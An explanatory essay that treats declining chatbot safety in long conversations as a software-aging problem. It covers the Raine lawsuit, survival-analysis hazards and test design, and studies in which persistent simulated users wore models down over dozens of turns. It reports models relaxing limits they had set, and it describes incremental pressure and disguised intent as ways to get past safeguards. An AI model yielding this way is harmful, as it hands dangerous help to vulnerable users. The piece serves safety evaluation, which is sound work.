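# Treating safety degradation over long conversations as a software aging problem

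## What software aging is and how a chat agent might show it

Software aging is the tendency of a program to fail more often the longer it runs. Engineers have studied it since the 1990s in systems such as telephone billing and office workstations, and they usually treat it with rejuvenation, a planned restart before a failure occurs. A chat agent is a language model that converses with a user and may carry notes from one session to the next. Because it also runs for a long time and accumulates material, its safety behaviour might degrade in the same way, and the engineers' methods for measuring and treating aging might apply to it.

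OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" than in short ones. It also said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

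OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" but named none. On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. Fortune covered the suit in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025). A day later, a spokesperson gave Gizmodo nearly the same sentence about degrading safeguards for its article on the Raines, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's statement was connected to the suit.

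In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine's parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that their exchanges eventually exceeded 650 messages a day, and that the model at first responded to his distress with sympathy but later helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. The litigation has since grown considerably. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers new complaints that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed on various grounds in one week of October 2026.

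### How a program ages

Software can age even though its code doesn't change. The explanation rests on the difference between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a mistake in the code. When the faulty code runs, it puts the program into a wrong internal state, which engineers call an error. A failure is what the user notices, such as a crash or a wrong result. With many bugs, the failure comes almost immediately after the faulty code runs. In an aging program, errors accumulate for a long time before they cause a failure.

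The classic example is a memory leak. A program reserves a block of memory for each customer request and, because of a programmer's oversight, never releases it. One lost block makes no difference, but after enough requests the machine runs out of memory and the program slows down or crashes. Restarting the program frees all the memory. The fault is still in the code, so the leak starts again from zero.

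*Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) gave this remedy its name and defined it as stopping an application gracefully and restarting it "at a clean internal state". Huang and colleagues worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and described its use in a system that collected telephone billing data. A server that must run indefinitely restarts when it is least busy. A long scientific computation restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, so that it does not lose all its work. Restarting causes downtime, and Huang and colleagues used a four-state model to derive the conditions under which it is still worthwhile.

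For some years the evidence for software aging was mostly anecdotal. In *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998) tried to measure it by recording the state of UNIX workstations at Duke University every fifteen minutes for about 53 days. Four machines went down at least once, and the probable causes included shortages of memory and swap space, which is disk space used as extra memory. Three others never went down, but they were aging too. A statistical test that allows for the daily cycle of use showed that their free memory fell and their internal system tables grew.

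Garg and colleagues used these trends to calculate an "estimated time to exhaustion" for each resource. One machine, Jefferson, began with about 67,600 kilobytes of free memory and lost about 972 a day, so it would run out in about 70 days. The table of open files on the same machine would have taken more than 5,000 days to fill, so an administrator could ignore it. Garg and colleagues acknowledged that the method treats each resource alone and leaves out sudden spikes in demand, and that the estimates did not fully explain when machines failed. A worsening indicator is a reason to expect failures, but it is weaker evidence than a count of failures. The same caution applies to conversations, where many studies have measured consistency or recall and few have measured refusal.

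A program can age simply by running for a long time, even if separate errors don't pile up. In February 1991, a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an incoming Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and introduced a small inaccuracy when it converted the count for its tracking calculation. The inaccuracy grew the longer the computer ran without a reboot, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Four days before the attack, the Patriot project office had warned users about very long running times, but it did not specify how often to reboot because officials assumed that nobody would run the system long enough for the inaccuracy to matter.

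Grottke, Matias and Trivedi (2008), in *The fundamentals of software aging*, remarked that thirteen years of research had focused mostly on the effects of aging and neglected its concepts. This neglect matters more for conversations, where "error" and "restart" have no obvious meaning until someone defines them.

### What can change in a chat agent

When a user sends a message, the application around the model assembles one long text, called the context. It contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any notes retrieved from earlier sessions, and the new message. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. On the next turn, the application supplies the whole text again, now one exchange longer.

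The model itself keeps nothing between turns. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are the same at turn 500 as at turn 1, unless the provider replaces them with a newer version, which has nothing to do with the length of the conversation. Servers do store intermediate results to save time, but these are computed from the same text. The safety training that OpenAI describes as degrading is therefore still intact in the weights. If anything degrades, it is the training's influence on behaviour when a long text precedes the new request.

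The text that changes sits in two places, the context and the memory store. The context grows with every turn, and a long conversation eventually reaches the limit of what the model can read at once. Many applications then replace the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and continue from that. The memory store is separate from the context and outlasts the session. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI described ChatGPT's memory as saving details that might be useful in future conversations and treating them as part of the conversation record. The feature was on by default, so an agent in a new chat may still have details from earlier ones.

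A chat agent may also use classifiers, separate programs that check replies and block some of them. OpenAI wrote that its classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimate how severe it is. This kind of error can happen on the first message, and a restart would not fix it.

If the weights are fixed and the model keeps no state between turns, any aging in a long conversation must be in its text. A researcher who has the complete context can therefore save it as a file and run the next turn from it as many times as needed. Rebooting the server would not rejuvenate the agent, because the application would send the same aged text to the restarted machine. The equivalent of a restart is a new context, and a full restart also requires an empty memory store.

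The rest of the vocabulary carries over as follows.

| Term | In a running program | In a chat agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A mistake in the code, such as a missing instruction to release memory | A weakness left by training, such as safety behaviour that holds less well after a long history |
| Error | A block of memory that the program holds and no longer uses | A bad earlier reply in the context, a summary that omits a warning, a false stored memory |
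| Gradual decline | Slower responses | Drift: a gradual departure from the model's starting behaviour or instructions |
| Failure | A crash, a hang or corrupted data | A safety failure: a response that breaks a safety rule fixed before the test |
| Age | Time since the last start, or work done since then | Conversation age: turns, tokens, sessions or stored memories since the last fresh start |
| Rejuvenation | A planned restart | A new conversation, with the memory store cleared or cleaned |
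| Checkpoint | A saved earlier state | An earlier point in the conversation, or a summary of it |

The row for faults is the least certain. An engineer can trace a memory leak to the line of code responsible, but nobody can identify the weights that make a model yield at turn 200, so "fault" here refers to a hypothesis about those weights. The other rows follow from how the parts work, though only a test can show whether errors in a context accumulate towards a safety failure.

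Both ways of aging have plausible counterparts in a chat agent. An over-indulgent reply at turn 30 becomes part of what the model reads at turn 31, where it may serve as a precedent for another, so such replies can accumulate much as leaked blocks of memory do. Length alone may also be enough, as with the Patriot's clock, because the developer's instructions become a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows, whatever else it contains. The memory store can also go wrong in its own ways, four of which are distinguished by AgingBench, a benchmark for agents with memory.

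### Where the comparison is weak

Leaked memory is useless, but the text of a long conversation is often what makes a chat agent worth using, because it records what the user is working on and what has already been tried. A restart discards that text, and the user has to explain everything again.

A fresh start can also make the agent less safe. Suppose a user tells the agent at turn 10 about thoughts of suicide and at turn 200 asks a question that would look innocent from anyone else. The early disclosure is the agent's best reason for treating the question with care, and a fresh start would delete it. OpenAI evidently has this in mind, since it wrote that it was researching ways to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT had months of evidence of a crisis and still assumed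 innocent intent at each new interaction. If that is right, at least part of the trouble was that the accumulated history had too little effect on the replies, which is close to the opposite of aging. Unlike leaked memory, which never helps a server, a longer history could in principle make an agent safer.

The other difficulty is that a user can steer a conversation in a way that nobody steers a memory leak. A user who wants a forbidden answer may approach it in small steps. If that takes twenty turns, failures will cluster around turn twenty, and a graph of failures against turns will look like aging even though it reflects how long the attack takes. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, that Adam disguised the purpose of his questions, is roughly this kind of claim.

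The problem can arise even when the user isn't hostile. According to the complaint in the Raine case, OpenAI's systems flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm content in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. The boy could have been in deepening distress, or the model could have been making things worse. It is impossible to tell which from the flags alone. Software engineers face a milder version of this problem with workload. Garg and colleagues wrote of errors that accrue with time, load or both, but they could observe a machine's load from outside, whereas the load in a conversation is partly a response to what the agent said earlier. A fresh-start control addresses this by giving the same model the same request with no conversation before it, so that only the history differs. Whatever the Raine case establishes about liability, it cannot establish aging, because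 a court case contains no such comparison.

### Other things that go by the name of aging

Existing work on software aging and language models mostly studies something other than safety in long conversations. In *A Comprehensive Software Aging Analysis in LLMs-Based Systems*, Santos, Machida and Andrade tested the server process, the ordinary program that loads a model and answers requests. They ran three open models, Pythia, OPT and GPT-Neo, on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A second computer sent the same short question ("how do i make money?") every ten seconds, every five seconds or every second. Each of the nine combinations of model and request rate ran for 48 hours.

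Memory use rose in all nine. It rose fastest with OPT under the heaviest load, but a heavier load did not always bring faster growth, since Pythia's memory use grew fastest at the middle rate. Some of the growth came from programs unrelated to language models, such as the firmware updater. Santos, Machida and Andrade also cautioned that a trend does not by itself prove aging, for which one would also want to see problems after prolonged use. They did not examine whether the answers changed, and because the question was always the same, they could not have tested the effect of a growing conversation. A leak like this may slow or crash a chat service, and a reboot fixes it, but it gives no reason to expect the model's answers to become less safe.

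Other experiments test programs written by a language model. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, had a code-generating platform produce four small web applications and put each under load for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four, while response times rose in two and fell in two. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, extended the work to programs in JavaScript, Python and Rust, and again found that memory growth was the most consistent sign of aging. They also tested comparable programs written by people, some of which aged as much or more. In both studies the model had finished writing the code before testing began, so the experiments measured aging in ordinary software rather than in the model.

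Aging in a chat agent's behaviour is separate from aging in the software that runs it. The replies may get worse even when the server works properly and the code around it has no leaks, because the cause, if there is one, lies in the model's input. Engineers' statistical methods for studying software aging apply to this case more easily than their measurements of memory use do.

### Aging as a rising hazard

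Even without aging, long conversations would contain more failures than short ones because they contain more replies. To demonstrate aging, a study must show that the risk of failure at each turn rises as the conversation goes on. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, provides a way to measure that risk.

A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it. The hazard at a given turn is the probability that a conversation has a safety failure at that turn if it has had none before. The survival curve shows the share of conversations still without a failure after each turn. Suppose a tester follows 100 invented conversations for up to four turns.

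| Turn | Still running with no failure | First failure at this turn | Ended after this turn without a failure | Hazard | Survival after this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 4% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 36 | 5% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 10% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 65.7% |

The hazard is the number of first failures divided by the number of conversations that could still have one, so at turn 3 it is 4 out of 40. To survive to a given turn a conversation has to get through every turn up to it, and survival is therefore a product. After turn 3 it is 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 82%. In symbols, with h(t) for the hazard and S(t) for survival:

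S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The number of failures is the same at every turn, but the hazard rises fivefold because fewer conversations are left to fail. A plot of the failure count alone would not show this rise.

Of these 100 conversations, 84 ended before any failure, perhaps because the user left or the test stopped at turn 4. Statisticians call this censoring: the tester knows only that the conversation would have lasted at least that long without a failure. The calculation in the table counts each conversation for as long as the tester could see it and then drops it, which gives a survival rate of 65.7%. Counting all 84 as safe would give 84%, which is too high because many of them stopped after one or two turns and never reached the more dangerous later turns. Leaving them out would be worse, giving 0%, because all 16 remaining conversations failed. The calculation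 assumes that conversations stop for reasons unrelated to an approaching failure. If users tend to leave just as a conversation starts to go wrong, the estimated hazard will be too low.

Aging means that the hazard rises with conversation age. A constant hazard can cause many failures without any aging. At a steady 4% per turn, only about 13% of conversations would get through 50 turns without a failure, yet the fiftieth turn would be exactly as risky as the first. A restart would therefore not help. Four turns would have an 85% chance of passing without a failure whether they ran in one conversation or were split across two fresh ones. With the rising hazard in the table, the chance for four turns in one conversation is 65.7%, and a reset after the second turn that fully returned the agent to its starting state would raise it to 0.912 × 0.912, or about 83%. Rejuvenation helps only when the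 hazard rises, so the shape of the hazard has to be known before anyone designs a reset.

OpenAI's statement that a model "might eventually" give a bad answer after many messages fits either a hazard that rises during the conversation or a small constant hazard repeated over many messages. The remark that safeguards are less reliable in long interactions suggests a rising hazard, but OpenAI published no failure rates by conversation length with it.

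In their complaint, the Raines cite the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 to point out that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions and 73.5% on tests with several turns. The large gap is a fair criticism of any safety evaluation that stops after one question. But the scores come from different tests, and neither test follows the same request through a conversation as it gets longer. The drop could be due to harder questions in the second test, or to the same risk of failure on every turn with more turns in which to fail.

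## Defining a safety failure and running an aging test

To find out whether a chat agent ages, a researcher has to put the same request to it at several points in a growing conversation and check whether the answers become less safe. The researcher must first decide what counts as a failure, how to measure the conversation's age, how to test the agent without disturbing the conversation, and how to handle a user who keeps pushing for an unsafe answer. A poor choice on any of these can make safety appear to decline when it hasn't, or hide a real decline.

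### What counts as a failure

The most obvious failure is harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon. The grading rule also has to cover partial help. Anthropic gave an example in the system card, or safety report, that it published with its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. When a test prompt asked for an injection dose, the model declined to name one but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded many replies like this as failures because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule would have passed them, so the researcher has to set the rule before the test and apply it the same way at every conversation age.

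Needless refusal is the opposite mistake. A test that counts only harmful help would give a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything, so Anthropic also measures how often its models refuse acceptable questions on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of the acceptable questions about suicide and self-harm through the API, which developers build on, and 0.45% on claude.ai, the consumer site. All of these were single questions, so needless refusals could still become more common late in a conversation.

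A missed sign of crisis is harder to define because responding well takes two steps: recognising distress and referring the user to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at the first but frequently failed at the second. Over a long conversation, an agent could keep recognising distress but gradually stop mentioning hotlines, and a test that scored only recognition would miss the change. The sign may also be spread over many messages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, although the whole conversation can. Whoever judges a reply in such a case therefore has to read the earlier messages as well.

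The remaining kind of failure is a forgotten restriction. For example, a user tells an agent at the start not to delete any files, and two hundred turns later it deletes one. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember led to a model that stayed aligned for longer. This failure is often the easiest to score, because a program can check whether the file is still there.

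These failures may not worsen together, so a researcher should count each one separately. If harmful help falls by three percentage points over a conversation and needless refusals rise by three, the combined failure rate will stay flat even though the agent's behaviour has changed.

### Turns, tokens, sessions or memories

A conversation's age can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can determine which of two agents looks more durable. For example, we could compare two hypothetical agents by recording when each one's safe-response rate first drops below 95%.

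| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added per turn | 200 | 1,000 |
| Age at the drop, in turns | 100 | 40 |
| Age at the drop, in tokens | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Agent A lasts more than twice as long as Agent B in turns, but Agent B lasts twice as long in tokens. Both rankings are correct. Turns are the natural unit for measuring how long a user can safely keep chatting. But if the amount of text weakens the safety behaviour, tokens are the better measure, and Agent A only looks durable because its replies are short.

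A researcher who reports a token count has to specify whether it covers everything since the last fresh start or only what the model reads now. The two counts differ after compaction, which can reduce 100,000 tokens of history to 5,000 without restarting the conversation.

Turns and tokens may not be enough to measure the age of an agent with a memory store. Someone who talks to an assistant for ten minutes a day never has a long conversation, but after a year the assistant may hold hundreds of notes about them. The relevant age here is the number of sessions or stored memories. Two agents with the same number of sessions can still hold different numbers of memories, since one may save a single note per session and the other twenty.

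Recording all of these at every checkpoint takes almost no extra work. The researcher should still choose one for the main analysis before looking at the results, because otherwise it's tempting to pick whichever shows the steepest decline.

### Testing on a copy

If a tester asks for weapon instructions at turn 20, the request and the reply are both in the context at turn 21. They might make the agent warier or more likely to comply with harmful requests, in which case a later test would partly measure the effect of the earlier one.

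The tester can keep test requests from affecting the conversation because everything the agent has accumulated is text. At each checkpoint, say every ten turns, the tester saves the context and the memory store, adds one test request to a copy, records the reply and deletes the copy. The original conversation then continues without the test request. The tester should use the same set of requests at every checkpoint and run each request on several separate copies, since the software usually picks tokens partly at random. The memory store needs copying as well as the context, or the agent might save a note about the test and retrieve it later in the original conversation.

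OpenAI used the core of this technique before releasing GPT-5.5, when it had the new model write a new final reply to anonymised conversations between people and GPT-5.4. Inserting the same request at several points in each conversation and having the new model answer it each time would make this an aging test, though the history would contain another model's replies.

Each checkpoint also needs a fresh-start control with the same developer instructions. If the agent replies safely 97% of the time from a fresh start and 92% of the time at turn 50, the history accounts for the five-point drop. To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, the tester would also need refusal rates when the history is neutral padding.

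Repeating the control at every checkpoint matters most when a provider runs the model, because the provider may replace the model during the test. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 27% on a new mental-health test and the 3 October version scored 93%. A study that ran through that update without controls would have measured the update's effect rather than aging. A downloaded model's weights stay fixed, so one large set of control replies is enough.

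Tests for missed signs and forgotten restrictions need a slightly different control, one that keeps the earlier information but removes the turns in between. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts at turn 10 and asks an innocent-looking question at turn 200. The control puts the disclosure and the question in consecutive messages, so the agent has the same relevant facts without the 190 turns between them. A control with only the question would be unfair, because an ordinary answer would be correct without the disclosure. For a restriction, the control states it and then immediately gives the agent a reason to break it.

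The number of replies at each checkpoint limits what the test can detect. With 100 replies, a rate of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and an agent that fails once in a thousand replies would have a 90% chance of showing no failures. This is a good reason to use difficult requests, on which failures are common enough to count. The resulting rates will be much worse than in ordinary use, but the test is meant to measure how they change with age.

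### Pressure from the user

Many tests of long conversations use a second language model to play the user. It reacts to what the agent says, as a person would, but it may also push harder as the conversation goes on. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on a training method for models that handle images as well as text, attributes the drop in safety over several turns to both the longer conversation and attacks that get stronger and better hidden.

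The simulated user can also put too little pressure on the agent under test. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models talk with children, used a language model to play the child, and that model sometimes refused to write the follow-up questions. Such refusals reduce the pressure for reasons unrelated to the agent's own behaviour.

One solution is to script the user's messages. If every conversation uses the same messages in the same order, and the later ones push no harder than the early ones, pressure can't explain a decline. But a script can't react to the agent's replies. By turn 20 the scripted user may be answering a question that the agent never asked, and the agent may respond differently to such an odd conversation than to a real one.

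Alternatively, the tester can let the user adapt and measure the pressure separately. The simplest way is to send the user's message from turn 40 to the model in a new conversation. An unsafe reply there too would suggest that the message itself caused the failure. If the model refuses the message in a new conversation but complies at turn 40, something in the history made the difference. This works only for messages that restate the request, since others ("and the second step?") make no sense on their own.

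Testing copies with fixed requests keeps the pressure of the final request constant, but it doesn't remove pressure from earlier in the conversation. Testing whether ordinary conversation ages an agent therefore requires some histories in which nobody asks for anything harmful.

### Safety over 51 replies

Most multi-turn tests are short, commonly three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for much longer. They tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for specialised medical advice that a doctor should give or for dangerous information about building weapons. Salmani and Lewis withheld the exact wording of the requests.

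After the opening request, a second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the harmful aim. A program called Llama Guard 4 classified every reply as safe or unsafe. Salmani and Lewis measured age by "depth", the position of a message in the conversation, with the opening request at depth 0. Replies fall on the odd numbers, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first.

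They ran two experiments. In the shorter one, the agent wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and the branching continued to depth 11, which produced 2,048 complete conversations. They repeated this with ten random seeds for every model and request. The longer experiment went to depth 101, where branching would be impossible, so they sampled 2,500 conversations without branches for each model and request. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge marked safe.

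| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe-response rate fell in all six cases. The decline began around depth 3 or 4, and most of it had happened by the sixth reply. The starting rates in the shorter experiment are uncertain because each comes from only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. A rate of 85% means 17 out of 20 replies were safe, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The fall is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

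This is strong evidence that a safe first reply is a poor guide to the fifty-first when a user persists. It's less clear whether it's evidence of aging. Aging means a rising hazard, which the safe-response rate doesn't measure because it also counts replies after a conversation's first failure. If every reply after the first unsafe one were also unsafe, the safe-response rate would equal the survival curve. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, survival would then fall from 90% to 46% over five replies, a hazard of about 13% per reply, and from 46% to 28% over the next 45, a hazard of about 1% per reply. On that assumption, the hazard drops steeply, which is the opposite of aging.

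Conversations probably do recover sometimes, and if so, these rates are compatible with many different hazards. Only a first-failure analysis could show which hazard is right, and it needs the record of each conversation. Salmani and Lewis published aggregate results, and they recommend that future tests look at the time to the first unsafe reply. The answer affects when a reset is useful. If agents get stuck after a failure, resetting them afterward would help, but resetting early to prevent the failure would bring little benefit.

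User pressure is the other main difficulty, and Salmani and Lewis tried to measure it separately by having Llama Guard classify the simulated user's messages too. The share of safe user messages generally rose, and after depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above half for much of the conversation, but the agent's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation history affects the replies, perhaps because earlier concessions make later ones more likely.

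Salmani and Lewis also acknowledge a weakness in the argument. A message can look safe to a classifier and still serve the harmful aim, as when the user asks an innocent-sounding question about the agent's previous answer. By turn 40, a user who has already obtained half of the forbidden information may not need to say anything openly harmful. Sending the later messages to the model in new conversations would have been a stronger check. Salmani and Lewis describe their result as degradation under sustained persistence and do not attribute it to length alone.

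Two requests are enough to show that the decline happens, but too few to show how common it is across harmful requests, let alone in conversations where the user wants nothing harmful. The medical request ended with lower rates than the weapons request in all three models, so the subject evidently makes a difference.

### When the judge is wrong

Salmani and Lewis used a single automatic judge and left comparison with human reviewers to later work. How much this matters depends on whether the judge's errors change as the conversation gets longer. Let s be the true share of safe replies, a the chance that the judge marks a safe reply as unsafe, and b the chance that it marks an unsafe reply as safe. Then

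measured safe-response rate = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

If the judge's error rates, a and b, are the same at every age, a true fall of ten points appears as a fall of 10 × (1 − a − b) points. With a at 5% and b at 15%, the tester would see a fall of eight points. A judge that is better than chance and has constant error rates therefore understates aging, but it can't show aging where there is none.

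A judge whose error rate rises as the conversation gets longer is more dangerous. Suppose the true rate stays at 98% and b stays at 10%. If a rises from 2% early on to 12% later, the measured rate falls from 96% to 86% even though the agent hasn't changed. This could easily happen when the judge reads the whole conversation, since a harmless reply may look worse after fifty messages about weapons. Salmani and Lewis raise this possibility and mention comparing scores with and without the history as a first check, but they give no figures for it.

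Judge error probably doesn't explain most of the result. To produce even the smallest fall, from 100% to 44%, the judge would have to mark more than half of the safe replies at depth 101 as unsafe while making almost no such mistakes at the start. The exact rates are less certain, particularly for the medical request, where the line between general information and improper advice is blurred.

Researchers can check a judge by having people label a sample of replies from each checkpoint without telling them which checkpoint each reply came from. They can then use the labels to estimate a and b separately for early and late replies. Hiding the history from the judge takes less work and is suitable for weapon instructions, which are harmful wherever they appear, but not for a missed sign of crisis, because that reply is wrong only in light of the earlier conversation.

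### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

The developers' own figures are often much better. For *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI assembled difficult long conversations from realistic scenarios, choosing those in which a model was likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them. It also wrote that when users asked for suicide or self-harm instructions, the new version of GPT-5 was safer and its safety held up better over long conversations.

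OpenAI's result differs sharply from the 15 to 44%, but the two don't contradict each other because the tests were different. OpenAI tested a large commercial model that it had just trained to handle this subject, whereas Salmani and Lewis tested smaller open models on other subjects against a user who never gave up. OpenAI also didn't define "reliability" or give the number of turns, so outsiders can't tell whether its long conversations had 20 replies or 200. The figure suggests that steep decline isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 had stopped aging, which would require rates at several ages.

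In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 complied with its rules in 91% of a different set of over 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The higher 95% figure is not evidence that longer conversations are safer, because the two sets contain different conversations.

Automatic graders produced the 91% figure. OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies, and these experts agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Expert labels are therefore a somewhat noisy standard for checking an automatic judge, and a decline of a few points would be hard to detect in a small sample of them.

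The histories in OpenAI's tests are not neutral either. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI said that its offline tests typically use very long conversations in which the earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model follows bad precedents, but it doesn't measure how often the new model would produce such replies itself, because the precedents are there from the start.

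OpenAI's more recent work concentrates on warning signs that build up slowly. It addresses the failure the Raines alleged, too little use of the conversation history. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

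Newer system cards also include conversations with simulated users, but companies score them differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses adversarial simulated users that react to the model, and reports the share of individual messages that followed the company's policies. On self-harm, this was 91.3%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 84.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant. Anthropic instead reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 60% of conversations through the API, with a margin of error of 14 points, and in 94% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions. On single messages, it scored 99.3% through the API.

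The 91.3% and 60% figures can't be used to rank the two models, because the share of acceptable replies doesn't determine the share of conversations that are acceptable throughout. If a conversation has ten replies and each has an independent 91.3% chance of being acceptable, about 40% of conversations will be acceptable throughout. If the failures are concentrated in a few conversations, the figure could be as high as 91%. *SaFeR-Steer* avoids this problem by including several measures, such as the share of conversations with any unsafe reply, failures on the final turn, and survival through turn 8.

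The objections to GPT-4o's scores in the Raines' complaint also apply to the drop from 99.3% to 60% for the same Claude model. The simulated users were trying to steer the model towards harm, so their messages may have been harder to handle than the single messages. Also, if every reply had the same 5% chance of failure, only about 60% of ten-reply conversations would have no failures.

Anthropic's reviewers found more direct evidence. In the test conversations, they noticed that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". A constant risk on every turn doesn't readily explain this change within a conversation. Anthropic wrote that the pattern was not pervasive and that its instructions on claude.ai partly corrected it, but still listed sustaining judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

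OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, significantly harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. In its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, a model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts, which is stricter than an average over messages. Better resistance lowers the overall failure rate, but the rate could still rise with conversation age.

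### Testing for a trend

Once each checkpoint has a rate, the tester must determine whether the rates are falling or merely fluctuating. Engineers who study software aging often use the Mann-Kendall test for this, and Garg and colleagues applied a seasonal version to data from their workstations. The test checks only whether later values tend to be lower than earlier ones, so the decline doesn't have to follow a straight line.

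Suppose that a tester measures the safe-response rate at eight checkpoints, ten turns apart, and gets 98, 96, 97, 94, 95, 92, 91 and 89%. The test compares each rate with every later one and scores +1 if the later rate is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. Eight checkpoints make 28 pairs. The later rate is higher in two of them (96 to 97 and 94 to 95) and lower in the other 26, so the total is

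S = 2 − 26 = −24

If there were no trend and the checkpoints were independent, every order of these eight rates would be equally likely. S would then average zero, and its variance for n checkpoints without ties would be

n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 18 = 8 × 7 × 21 / 18 ≈ 65.3

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 8.08. To get a Z score, the tester moves S one step towards zero, a small correction for the fact that S takes only whole values, and divides by the standard deviation:

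Z = (−24 + 1) / 8.08 ≈ −2.85

A Z score this far from zero would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. Eight checkpoints are also few enough to count every possible order, and 35 of the 40,320 fall at least this consistently.

Sen's slope estimates how fast the rate is falling, which the test does not measure. It is the median of the slopes between all 28 pairs of checkpoints. For example, the slope between the first and last is (89 − 98) / 7 ≈ −1.29 points per checkpoint. The median here is about −1.18 points per checkpoint, a fall of roughly 0.12 points per turn. Because it's a median, one unusual checkpoint has little effect on it.

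Measuring the slope also separates how safe an agent is from how fast its safety declines. A safeguard that raises every score by the same amount makes an agent safer without slowing its aging. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, explicitly telling the model that the user was a child raised the overall quality of its replies, but quality still fell over the conversation, and the rate of decline did not change significantly (p = 0.127). The study measured a total quality score rather than refusal, and the non-significant result may only mean that there was too little data.

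The Z score of −2.85 is probably weaker evidence of a decline than it appears, because checkpoints from the same conversation share earlier context and so are not independent. If the agent happens to make a bad concession at turn 15, the concession stays in the context at every later checkpoint and may lower all the later rates. The rates can therefore drift far in one direction because of chance events, even without a general tendency to fall.

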